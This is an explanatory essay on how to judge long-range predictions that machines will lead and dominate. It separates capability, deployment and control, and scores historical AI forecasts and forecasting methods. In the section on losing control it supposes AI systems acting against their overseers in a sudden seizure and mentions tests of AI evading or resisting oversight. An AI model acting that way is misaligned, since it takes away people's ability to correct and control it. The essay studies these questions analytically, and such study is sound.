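# Will machines come to lead and dominate? How to judge long-range predictions about AI

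## What would have to be true for machines to lead and dominate?

The expectation that machines will one day run human affairs is older than the electronic computer. Today it concerns artificial intelligence (AI), the branch of computing that builds systems to do work that people otherwise do by thinking, such as translating, diagnosing, planning or writing software. Engineers, novelists, company heads and politicians have all voiced this expectation, but have meant different things by it. Some expect machines to outperform people at most work, some expect people to hand most work over to machines, and some expect people to lose the power to stop the machines. Evidence for one of these claims may not support the others.

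Samuel Butler, a young Englishman living in New Zealand, wrote the best-known early version in a letter to a Christchurch newspaper, signed "Cellarius". *Darwin Among the Machines* (Butler, 1863) applied Darwin's theory of evolution, published four years earlier, to clocks and steam engines. Butler observed that machines had developed from the lever to the engines of the steamship *Great Eastern* far faster than animals and plants develop, and that people were making them more powerful every day. He predicted that people would eventually be to machines what horses and dogs are to people, and called this "simply a question of time" without giving a date.

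Butler reused the essay in his 1872 novel *Erewhon* (Osborne, *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise*). Alan Turing, the British mathematician who helped found computer science, pointed to that novel in a 1951 lecture, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He argued that thinking machines would not die and could sharpen one another's wits, so they would soon outstrip human powers, and at some stage "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Scholars still disagree about how far he was joking. He gave no date for the takeover. He came closest in a radio talk the same year, when he said that if machines ever surpassed people in intelligence, it would almost certainly happen within the next thousand years.

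A prediction without a deadline cannot turn out false, because its defender can always say the time has not yet come. Butler's letter is also hard to refute because it counts dependence on machines as servitude. He urged his readers to destroy every machine at once, and added that if they found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. By that standard, machines already ruled Victorian England, since it could not do without steam.

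Under a usable definition of *machine dominance*, AI systems make most of the consequential decisions, and humans could not in practice overrule or replace those systems. Steam engines did not dominate in this sense, because they made no decisions, however badly people needed them. An AI whose advice a government followed on every budget would not dominate either, if the government could still ignore it. Dominance could be good or bad (Butler thought that domesticated humans would probably be better off), and it does not require machines to be conscious or humans to die. People could still disagree about what counts as "most" and "consequential", so anyone who wanted to bet on the claim would have to list the decisions, such as interest rates, arrests, military strikes, hiring, and perhaps the design of the next AI system.

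### Capability, deployment and control

A forecast about AI may concern what machines can do (capability), how widely people use them (deployment) or who has the final say (control). For example, a car insurer might buy an AI system that is as capable as its human assessors at assessing damage claims. Rival insurers buy it too, and within a few years its deployment is so wide that it settles nearly every claim in the country. People still have control, because the head of claims can reverse any settlement or switch the system off and bring the assessors back within days, and a court can order the company to pay.

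Control could pass to the software later even if the software never improved. Suppose the assessors retire and the company trains no new ones, the files grow too complicated for a person to follow, and customers leave any insurer that takes more than a minute to pay. The company could still switch the software off, but it could not then handle claims fast enough to keep its customers. The definition includes the words "in practice" to cover cases like this.

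In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the American research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it enters widely used products, and when it begins to have measurable effects on productivity, jobs or security. (Language models drafted most of the study's text, and the researchers checked and revised it.) A computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right. The gaps between these stages vary widely. American manufacturing took two to four decades to show sector-wide productivity gains from electricity, whereas ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months.

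Their last stage is social transformation, but a transformed society may still govern itself. Electricity changed nearly everything about factory work, yet it has no authority over anyone. To judge whether machines would dominate, one also has to ask who would have the power to refuse.

People could lose that power suddenly or gradually. In a sudden seizure, AI systems act against the people who are supposed to control them, and win. A system inside a single laboratory might be enough for this, and the event would have a date. In a gradual handover, which has no such date, people give up power through steps that are all voluntary and mostly look sensible. This is what happens to the insurer, and it is closer to what Butler described, with machines gaining ground "day by day" while more and more people spend their lives tending them. Tests of whether AI systems evade or resist their overseers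 are mainly evidence about a seizure. Evidence of a handover would come from how often people still overrule the machines they use, and what they lose by doing so.

### What the usual terms measure

Most published forecasts give dates for *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), not for machines leading or dominating. AGI broadly means AI that matches or exceeds humans across most cognitive work, but definitions vary. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a much harder test. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

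Under a looser definition, some researchers think AGI already exists. Playtech.ro's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes a survey in which the publication Cybernews asked 103 researchers about systems that handle a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained human, including tasks outside their original training. About 22% answered that such systems exist. A sample of that size is weak evidence about the profession, but the result shows that a headline about "AGI" may be using the term loosely.

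The largest surveys of AI researchers use other terms. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A system that could not wire a house would fail this test, though it might pass the Institute's. They also asked about *full automation of labour*, the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption", so despite its name, full automation in this sense could arrive while everybody still had a job. Respondents placed it more than sixty years later than HLMI, even though the two events seem almost the same.

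Grace and colleagues also told respondents to ignore any advantage that comes simply from being human, such as being accepted as a jury member. Society trusts jurors with a final decision. HLMI as the survey defines it could therefore arrive in a country where every jury, parliament and board of directors remained human.

The survey had separate questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". In its account of the latest round, *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the Hungarian business site Portfolio stresses that the answers are not odds of extinction alone. They do not measure machine dominance either, because the wording includes a world with no people left to rule and seems to exclude a comfortable handover of the kind Butler imagined.

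A good definition also depends on what one is worried about. In a 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, Luke Muehlhauser began with an older and weaker definition of HLMI as machines that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human. To make this checkable, he required the machine to match a median-skilled paid worker in 95% of the occupations on the official American list, after at most six months of training and at no more than 10,000 times the worker's cost. He suggested that someone interested in the job market should instead ask about 70% of occupations, at the same cost as a human. For loss of control, he would pick a few occupations, such as AI research, computer security, negotiation and intelligence analysis, and ask when a machine could match the 90th percentile of workers in those at any price.

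If Muehlhauser is right about that last list, HLMI is not necessary for machine dominance, since a system might be very good at computer security and negotiation but unable to repair a boiler. The insurer's off-switch suggests that HLMI is not sufficient either. Writers still confuse the two senses of the term. In one passage, Sarma and colleagues attach the older, weaker wording to results that Grace and colleagues obtained with the stricter one.

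### Forecasts, warnings, scenarios and sales claims

A forecast that anybody can check names an event, a deadline and a probability. The forecast in Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* has all three, because the safety researcher it cites, who works at the AI company Anthropic, put the danger within the next ten years. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) sums up his own view by putting the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%, but his sentence gives no deadline. It is a warning meant to make people act, and it may be correct, but there is no date by which a reader could judge it wrong.

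In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a widely signed statement on the risk of extinction from AI, which gave no probability or date. Fisher and Severini (2025) note in *Making AI Inevitable* that the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, nonetheless presented it as the common assessment of experts, who were deeply divided.

Planners use scenarios to prepare for a course of events without claiming that it is likely. Sarma and colleagues recommend treating AGI forecasts this way, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. This is sensible advice for a ministry, but it does not help someone who wants to know whether the events described will happen. Readers also easily mistake a detailed scenario for a prediction.

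Some claims about AI come from companies with a product to sell. When OpenAI released its model Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, hinted that it might open the age of AGI, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek summary of a Bloomberg article. Pessimists are also suspected of self-interest. Fisher and Severini quote the investor Marc Andreessen, who holds that some of them are chief executives hoping for regulation that would shut out start-ups. Such motives are a reason to look harder for the event, the deadline and the number in a prediction, but they don't make it false.

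### How to score a probability

A single forecaster's *median* date is the year by which she thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened, so a median of 2050 leaves an even chance that it comes later or never. A group's median forecast is the middle answer. Some forecasts are conditional, meaning they hold only if something else happens first. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, describes a pilot study in which superforecasters (people with a proven record in forecasting tournaments) gave an 8% chance that AI progress would soon squeeze six years of advances into two. Their figure rose to 18% if AI systems outperform human researchers on month-long projects, so quoting the 18% without that condition more than doubles their forecast.

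One outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If someone gives an event a 90% chance and it does not happen, they have not necessarily made a mistake, because one in ten such events should not happen. Over many forecasts, readers can check *calibration*, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. About 70% of the events a well-calibrated forecaster calls 70% likely should happen.

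The usual measure of accuracy is the *Brier score*. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A 90% forecast that comes true scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01, and one that fails scores (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. A person who knows nothing and always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Because the gap is squared, confident forecasts that fail raise the average sharply. Suppose a forecaster says 90% ten times. If nine of the events happen, her average is 0.09. If only seven happen, it is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25, no better than if she had always said 50%.

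These scores are hard to use for predictions of catastrophe. If the next ten years pass safely, a forecast of 10% will score 0.01 and a forecast of 1% will score 0.0001. Both scores look excellent, although one forecast put the danger ten times higher than the other. Irving's 50% would score 0.25 whether or not the catastrophe happened, if it had a deadline and anyone survived to score it. Only many settled questions can separate good forecasters from bad ones, and Sarma and colleagues count the shortage of settled AGI forecasts among the field's main weaknesses.

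Without a track record, forecasters often start from a *base rate*, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The past cases they count make up the *reference class*. An estimate for machine dominance depends mostly on which class the forecaster chooses. New technologies have very often changed economies but have never governed one. Butler and Turing, however, both compared machines with animal species, and one species does sometimes displace another.

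### Two camps, one body of evidence

People who agree on all these terms still disagree about what is coming, even when they have technical knowledge. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025. Those in universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading AI companies.

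Fisher and Severini trace the wider dispute to beliefs about history. *Transformationalists*, as they call one camp, believe that continued AI development will change society profoundly. They class the inventor Ray Kurzweil as a strong transformationalist, who thinks this change is inevitable, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom as a weak one, who thinks it is likely if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible. *Skeptics* doubt that AI can or will live up to such expectations. Weak skeptics are willing to forecast far ahead but expect a different trend. Strong skeptics think such forecasts are meaningless or not worth making, so they don't predict that machines will stay subordinate either. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, deliberately limited his own estimate of AI's effects to ten years.

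Fisher and Severini say that three assumptions divide the camps. One concerns whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, and whether people could recognise it if it were. Philosophers such as John Searle have argued that nothing non-biological can be intelligent. This question matters more to arguments about AGI than to machine dominance, which depends on who makes the decisions. For example, a car insurance system that nobody can overrule has the same power over its customers whether or not it understands what a car is.

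People also disagree about how much history to reason from. Kurzweil extends his trend back to the Big Bang, whereas most economists look at decades and distrust anything longer.

The last is the shape of progress. Kurzweil accepts that each technology grows quickly and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but he thinks a new and steeper curve always follows, so overall progress keeps accelerating. His long-standing critic Theodore Modis replies that overall progress also follows an S-curve, and that we are only partway up it. It is hard to tell from data who is right, because an S-curve far below its ceiling grows by nearly the same percentage each year, just as an exponential does. People have made bad forecasts with both curves. In 1909 the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from coal extraction and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Modis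 fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72%, but the American figure is now about 92%.

Fisher and Severini conclude that none of these questions can be settled by scientific proof. That seems too strong for the question about the shape of progress. They cite economists who measured research productivity in several industries and found it halving roughly every 13 years. This decline is evidence for the skeptics, and a sustained reversal would be evidence against them. Fisher and Severini's point about the burden of argument is more convincing. A transformationalist needs favourable answers on intelligence, history and growth, and a strong transformationalist needs to be certain of all three.

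Even if the transformationalists are completely right, the question of control would remain open. Kurzweil himself expects human and machine intelligence to merge, and it would then be hard to say which dominated the other. Believing that AGI is inevitable also gives firms and governments a strong reason to race to build it. Fisher and Severini suspect that if AGI does become inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

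## How did forecasts of machine capability made before 2015 turn out?

Scientists have been predicting dates for machine intelligence since 1950, and many of those dates have passed, so the forecasts can now be checked. Nearly all of them were about capability rather than when people would lose control, so they show how well forecasters judged technical progress but are only indirect evidence about machine dominance.

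### Conversation and chess

The earliest dated forecast comes from Turing (1950), which described the *imitation game*, now usually called the Turing test. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and has to say which is which. Turing believed that by about 2000, computers would fool ordinary interrogators at least 30% of the time after five minutes of questioning.

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists in San Diego, have run several versions of the game with language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. For *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?*, Jones and Bergen (2023) let members of the public play online. With the best instructions they tried, OpenAI's GPT-4 passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people passed in 66%. The older GPT-3.5 passed in 20%, slightly below the 22% for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. A year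 later, in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) reported a randomised experiment with five-minute conversations. GPT-4 passed in 54% of them and people in 67%.

In that experiment each judge talked to only one partner, whereas Turing's interrogator compares two. Jones and Bergen therefore ran the three-party version in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). They told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, and interrogators took it for the human 73% of the time. The interrogators were right only 27% of the time, far below Turing's 70%. With the same instructions, they took Meta's LLaMa-3.1 for the human 56% of the time. They took GPT-4o, the baseline, for the human 21% of the time, so it would have failed Turing's test.

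Turing's prediction therefore came true about 25 years late, or a little less if the two-party results count. That is a fairly small error for a fifty-year forecast. His estimate of the storage needed was much further off. He thought about a billion binary digits, roughly 125 megabytes, would be enough. The version of LLaMa-3.1 in the experiment contains 405 billion adjustable numbers, so even at one binary digit each it would need about 400 times as much.

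The best-known forecast about chess had a much shorter deadline and missed by more. In November 1957, the American economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon and his colleague Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, provided that the rules let it compete. Simon presented the forecast in a lecture, published as Simon and Newell (1958), *Heuristic Problem Solving*. According to AGIRecord, an anonymous online tracker of AI predictions, the strongest programs of 1968 were still well below master level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, almost forty years after the prediction.

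Some people could tell at the time that Simon's ten-year chess forecast was wrong. The Chessprogramming wiki's *Herbert Simon* includes the recollections of a chess player who read about the program behind the forecast and laughed, because he "knew too much about chess". Simon never conceded the point. In the emails of Rapaport and Simon (1998), written the year after Deep Blue's victory, he called the predictions "a highly successful exercise in futurology" and said he would make them again for the same reasons. This is defensible only if a forecast counts as right however late the event happens, which would make his ten-year deadline meaningless.

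Chess mattered to these researchers because they treated it as a stand-in for general intelligence. In a study of past AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) quotes a history of the field in which young researchers of the 1950s and 1960s believe that understanding great chess playing means reaching the core of human thought. Deep Blue, however, only played chess. The Turing test has also turned out to measure something narrower than people expected. In the 2023 games, Jones and Bergen found that players judged mostly by linguistic style (35% of decisions) and by social and emotional traits (27%). A forecaster could therefore have predicted the date of either milestone correctly and still been wrong to take it as a sign that general intelligence had arrived.

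### Forecasts of human-level machines

Irving John Good, a British mathematician and cryptologist, made a series of forecasts that Muehlhauser has traced to their sources. In 1959 Good guessed that a "really useful artificial brain", if anyone built it within a century, would take 20 years, give or take a factor of one and a half, or until some time between about 1972 and 1989. He expected this machine to design a better one, which would start an "explosion" of progress and make it unnecessary for people to work. In 1962 he put the date at 1978. His 1965 article *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build one within the twentieth century. By 1970 he expected such a machine in about 1994,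 give or take ten years.

The century ended without such a machine. Good did at least give a probability, though only in words. If he meant 60%, his Brier score on that forecast is 0.36, which is worse than the 0.25 he would have scored with a 50% forecast, but not terrible. His revisions are more revealing. In 1959 he put the machine 20 years away, and in 1970 he put it 24 years away. He described slightly different machines, but his central date moved from 1979 to 1994, a delay of 15 years in the space of 11.

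Simon made perhaps the most quoted prediction, that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Writers often date it to 1965, but Muehlhauser places it in 1960, which makes the deadline 1980. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which their relative advantage was greatest, such as operating earth-moving equipment or serving customers face to face. Muehlhauser therefore doubts that Simon meant anything like high-level machine intelligence. This seems too generous, because people can keep a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines are better at all of them. Simon's claim about capability was wrong as written. The context shows only that he did not also predict that machines would be deployed so widely that people would have nothing to do.

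Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that gave AI its name, wrote in 1967 that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". Even if a generation means thirty years, that deadline passed in 1997, when a machine could beat Garry Kasparov at chess but none could hold a normal conversation. In 1961 Minsky had been more careful, saying only that machines "may" surpass people in general intelligence "within our lifetime". This had not happened when he died in 2016.

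A far more extreme forecast attributed to Minsky is probably not his. In 1970 the journalist Brad Darrach wrote in *Life* magazine that Minsky expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average person in three to eight years. Minsky vehemently denied saying this, and Muehlhauser gives good reasons to believe him. Bert Raphael, a researcher who had spent a lot of time with Darrach, complained that the article described demonstrations that had never happened. Darrach also claimed that the robot Shakey could roam the moon for months, when it could barely manage a straight corridor, and he got Turing's first name wrong, calling him "Ronald". Minsky later said he had shared the view of his colleague John McCarthy that an intelligent system was between four and four hundred years away. However, the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that view dates from 1981.

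The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. It did not arrive before 2005, and the rest of his forecast is still open because 2030 is a little over four years away.

### How typical were the optimists?

Muehlhauser read or skimmed several histories of AI and looked up many of the famous predictions in their original context. He concluded that excitement about human-level machines peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that people who quote the best-known predictions commonly exaggerate how wild they were. The great majority of early publications in the field contain no forecast. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a possibility for the next few decades. The collection of forecasts he examined has only three by individuals between 1971 and 1992, two by the roboticist Hans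 Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. All three were based on estimates of when computers would match the brain's processing power.

AI had a second boom in the early 1980s, but its promoters were mostly selling *expert systems*, programs that applied the rules of thumb of human specialists to a narrow task, rather than human-level machines. One of them, R1, configured orders for the Digital Equipment Corporation and was saving it an estimated $40 million a year by 1986. The industry grew from a few million dollars in 1980 to billions in 1988. Many senior researchers were uneasy, and at a panel in 1984 they introduced the phrase "AI winter" for the disaster they feared would follow if expectations rose too high. On this evidence, a few prominent AI researchers promised human-level machines for less than twenty years, and researchers remembered the embarrassment. This contradicts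 the common belief that AI researchers have made such promises in every decade since the war.

Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, was among some well-placed colleagues whom the optimists failed to convince even then. In 1961 he doubted that computers of the existing kind would suit tasks such as recognising patterns or translating languages, and suggested that these might need a different sort of machine, in which no single component had a simple function of its own. That description fits the neural networks behind today's language models, although he did not expect spectacular results from simulated nerve nets within a decade or two. Shannon was also one of the few to comment on control. He expected computers eventually to handle many low-level decisions, but wrote in 1963 that the prospect of machines getting smarter than people and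 starting to take over was "a long way in the future", if people ever had to face it.

John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs who did not claim to be an expert on computers, disagreed with McCarthy and Minsky at the same 1961 discussion. Minsky offered to bet that a properly programmed IBM 704 could read printed letters faster than a person. Pierce replied that these were "nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Muehlhauser thinks he might well have believed the optimists after fewer than 15 hours of study, but would probably have sided more with Shannon and Pierce after more than 40. Nobody can check this guess, and he made it knowing how the forecasts had turned out.

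The best evidence of what ordinary researchers believed is a 1972 survey, which the British AI researcher Donald Michie published the following year. In it, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence estimated when computers would show intelligence at the adult human level. About 27% said within 20 years, 32% said between 20 and 50 years, and 42% said more than 50. The first two periods ended in 1992 and 2022. Nobody could have shown during those fifty years that the largest group's forecast was too early. The respondents do not seem to have stated how confident they were, so their calibration is unknown, and Muehlhauser knows of no other expert survey until 2005. Still, the survey shows that, at least by 1972, Simon's twenty-year forecast was a minority view among people who knew the field.

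### The pessimists

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus published the most substantial early attack on AI, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, as a RAND paper in 1965. He observed that AI projects tended to start with a quick success and grand claims, then run into unexpected difficulties and end in disappointment. He predicted that the optimism of 1965 would fade in the same way and that a decent chess computer was still a long way off. His reason was that people use context to resolve the ambiguity of language and recognise objects by unconscious processes, and the programs of the day could imitate neither ability. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) calls this "astoundingly prescient", and Muehlhauser also finds Dreyfus largely correct about the methods of the 1960s, for roughly the right reasons.

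Dreyfus was wrong to treat the weaknesses of existing methods as limits on computers themselves. He wrote that computers might be near the boundary of what they could do, and that nothing could be done directly towards building intelligent machines. In the long run, he thought, such machines would require "non-digital automata". Armstrong and colleagues could already list digital machines that beat every human at chess, won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and produced understandable translations of most passages. The systems that passed Jones and Bergen's tests also run on digital computers. Dreyfus later said he had never claimed that AI was impossible, but Armstrong and colleagues rightly judge him by what he wrote in 1965.

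Pessimistic official forecasts had larger consequences. In 1966 an American advisory committee found that nobody had achieved machine translation of general scientific text and that none was "in immediate prospect", and the government cancelled its funding for translation projects. In Britain, the mathematician James Lighthill published a critical report on AI in 1973, and the government used it as the basis for ending support for AI research in all but two universities. Both judgements look sound for the ten years that followed, since AI researchers themselves were coming to see how hard the problem was. But Lighthill judged what AI could do at the time better than he judged whether it was worth funding, and in the 1980s a further report led the British government to restore the money.

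It would have been hard to know in advance whom to trust. Armstrong and colleagues compare Dreyfus with the Dartmouth organisers, who proposed in 1955 that ten men could make a significant advance in a single summer on problems such as getting machines to use language and improve themselves. The organisers had built computers and designed programming tools, and their proposal was detailed and aware of many difficulties. Dreyfus had no background in computing and was rude about people who did. The organisers deserved more trust on any reasonable measure of credentials, but they were badly wrong. Armstrong and colleagues recommend being less certain about all predictions rather than preferring outsiders, since most outsiders' predictions fail too. Their own remark in 2014, that nobody had yet completed any of the Dartmouth tasks, also called for less certainty, since within about a decade machines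 were using language well enough to pass for people.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Most assessments of past forecasts rely on a few striking examples. Armstrong and colleagues took a more systematic approach to Ray Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which contains many predictions for 2009. They split these predictions into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to judge them. Each volunteer received the statements in a random order and worked down the list for as long as they were willing, so nobody could pick out the easy or famous ones. The volunteers counted a prediction as true if it had come true by 2011, two years after Kurzweil's date.

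The volunteers made 531 assessments. They rated 146 of these true (27%), 82 weakly true (15%), 73 weakly false (14%) and 172 false (32%), and could not classify the other 58 (11%). They judged Kurzweil right or roughly right in about 42% of assessments. One volunteer judged all 172 statements and so made nearly a third of the assessments, but when Armstrong and colleagues averaged each volunteer's results separately, the percentages changed by only about one point. A separate group of online volunteers was harsher, rating 41% of the predictions false and 16% weakly false, but this exercise was neither blinded nor randomised.

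Whether 42% is good depends on how hard the predictions were, and nobody has a reliable measure of this. A forecaster who predicted only that computers would get faster could have scored 100%. Armstrong and colleagues thought that many of Kurzweil's statements were quite specific and found the result impressive, but they were less impressed by his self-assessment. Reviews that Kurzweil commissioned credited him with 102 correct predictions out of 108 (94%) and, in another count, 127 out of 147 (86%). The gap between these figures and 42% is a good reason not to rely on any forecaster's own account of their track record. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's method of extending the exponential trends in computing deserves more trust than his personal judgement.

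The exercise covered forecasts ten years ahead, mostly about computers and how people would use them, so it doesn't test Kurzweil's longer-range forecasts about machine intelligence. One of these, his consistent prediction that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029, already looks better than the forecasts of the 1960s. A computer passed Jones and Bergen's five-minute version four years early, although a longer interrogation by skilled judges would be harder to pass.

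### Ninety-five predictions and a misread column

The most cited statistical study of AI forecasts contains a serious mistake. *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had gathered for the Singularity Institute, an organisation concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Ninety-five of the predictions gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Armstrong reduced each of these to a single year, using the midpoint if the forecaster had given a range. He and Sotala then compared 62 predictions they believed were by experts with 33 they believed were by non-experts.

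The expert and non-expert predictions looked almost the same. Among the supposed experts, 21 of 62 (34%) expected AI between 16 and 25 years after the date of their prediction, as did 13 of the 33 supposed non-experts (39%). Within both sets, gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed had shown a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expert forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past failures, and that expertise added nothing to predictions of when AI would arrive.

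They also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", a popular joke that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions. Only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death, so they rejected the idea.

Katja Grace, who later led the large surveys of AI researchers, found the problem when she used the same data. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) explains that the public spreadsheet had no column separating experts from non-experts. It did have a column for how each forecaster had arrived at the prediction, with entries such as "causal model", "philosophical argument" and "expert authority". The label "expert authority" appeared on 62 predictions, which matched the number of supposed experts, and was absent from the other 33. Armstrong and Sotala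 had apparently taken this label to mean that the forecaster was an expert, when it described the type of argument used. Both agreed that their finding rested on this error.

The "expert" label did not separate experts from non-experts well. An AI researcher who gave reasons for a date would be classed as a non-expert, while a journalist who relied on what researchers had told him could be classed as an expert. Marcus Hutter, who researches the theory of AGI, was classed as a non-expert, and Darrach, the journalist whose *Life* article Minsky disowned, as an expert. Kurzweil, Good and Moravec each appeared in both groups because they had made several predictions and given reasons for only some of them.

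Armstrong then sorted the predictions again by who had made them. The table gives his corrected shares.

| Who made the prediction | AI expected in 10 to 25 years | AI expected in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All groups | 36% | 22% |

Researchers who worked specifically on AGI were twice as likely as other AI researchers to expect it in 10 to 25 years, and their views were closer to those of futurists than to those of their colleagues. People outside these three groups were by far the most sceptical. Armstrong warned that the data were "incredibly sparse", so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

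These differences do not show that AGI researchers know more. People who expect AGI soon have a stronger reason to spend their careers on it, so the field may attract optimists without making anyone a better forecaster. The original comparison had a similar weakness, which using the right column would not have fixed. It compared how far ahead people placed their dates, but two groups can give similar dates on average while one is considerably more accurate. Armstrong and Sotala conceded this in a brief aside but drew a bolder conclusion.

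Researchers have repeated the faulty finding even after it was corrected. Armstrong and colleagues repeated it in 2014, before anyone had noticed the error. Sarma and colleagues repeated it in 2026 as evidence that AGI forecasts are hard to calibrate. They had less excuse, because Grace had published her explanation, and her subjects had accepted it, ten years earlier.

Several of the original results do not depend on the misread column. Forecasters disagreed by decades, with a standard deviation of about 26 years among predictions up to 2100. The preference for dates 10 to 25 years away also holds in every group except the "others". Some people attribute this preference to self-interest, since such a date is close enough to make the work seem relevant but too distant to embarrass the forecaster in mid-career. The data can't confirm this motive, but they give readers reason to be suspicious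 of "about twenty years" when no model or argument comes with it, because people have given that figure since Good and Simon.

### Which forecasts get remembered

The collection also relies heavily on a few sources. Muehlhauser examined an edited version with 65 predictions by individuals and found that about 70% came from three groups: five from the earliest AI scientists, 18 from a close-knit circle of futurists who had met on internet mailing lists in the 1990s, and 23 from people the blogger Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. The people who assembled the data had links to those futurists and to the website that published most of Kruel's interviews. Muehlhauser suspects that researchers with different acquaintances would have found different forecasts, and he warns against drawing strong conclusions from patterns in this data.

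Famous quotations are an even worse sample of forecasts. Sceptics such as Shannon seldom gave a date, and "more than fifty years" is too dull to be memorable. Simon's forecast of twenty years is memorable because he was eminent and clearly wrong. A list of such quotations will make the whole profession look foolish, because people chose them for being wrong. Armstrong and colleagues cite Michie's survey as a hint that experts who volunteer predictions in public differ from the mainstream of their field, though they admit it is a single data point.

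Even a complete collection of forecasts would look worse than it should, because until AGI arrives, every forecast whose date has passed counts as a failure and none can count as a success. Suppose that AGI arrives in 2040. Predictions of 2035 and 2045 will then have been equally far out, but until 2040 only the first can appear mistaken. The 15 failures and no successes in Armstrong and Sotala's data were therefore guaranteed, and they are little evidence about the other 80 predictions. Simon and Minsky still missed by decades. But a sceptic who argues that AGI forecasts will always fail because they always have is relying on a record that could not have included a success.

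Forecasts of narrower achievements can be checked, because some of those events have happened. Chess took four times as long as Simon and Newell predicted, and the Turing test took about one and a half times as long as Turing predicted. Machines passed the easier version of that test before the date Kurzweil predicted. Dreyfus and Lighthill were right about the following decade, but Dreyfus was wrong about what digital computers could ever do.

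## How accurate are forecasts made ten or more years ahead in other fields?

Forecasters in politics, demography and engineering have also made predictions decades ahead, and many of the dates they gave have passed. Some of these forecasts could have come true by now, unlike those of human-level AI, so they are a fairer test of long-range forecasting. In 2019 Luke Muehlhauser reviewed the evidence on such forecasts for Open Philanthropy, which wanted to know how much to rely on forecasts of ten years or more when making grants. He concluded that it was difficult to learn much of value from past attempts.

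### Why old forecasts are hard to score

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. A precise one from 1972 was that the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air would reach 380 parts per million by 2000. The actual figure was about 370, so the forecast was slightly too high. A 1964 forecast was that by 2000 automation would have advanced from "many menial robot services to sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Its wording doesn't settle whether it came true, since a defender could point to Deep Blue's victory at chess and a critic to everything Deep Blue could not do.

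Even precise forecasts can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000 at about 232 million, but researchers who tried to score it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted people from age 15. Naming judges in advance can sometimes make a vague claim checkable. On the forecasting site Metaculus, a question about whether a disputed form of nuclear energy would prove effective before 2019 named two people to settle it and three physicists to vote if those two disagreed, although a forecast of this kind is partly a prediction of how the judges will behave.

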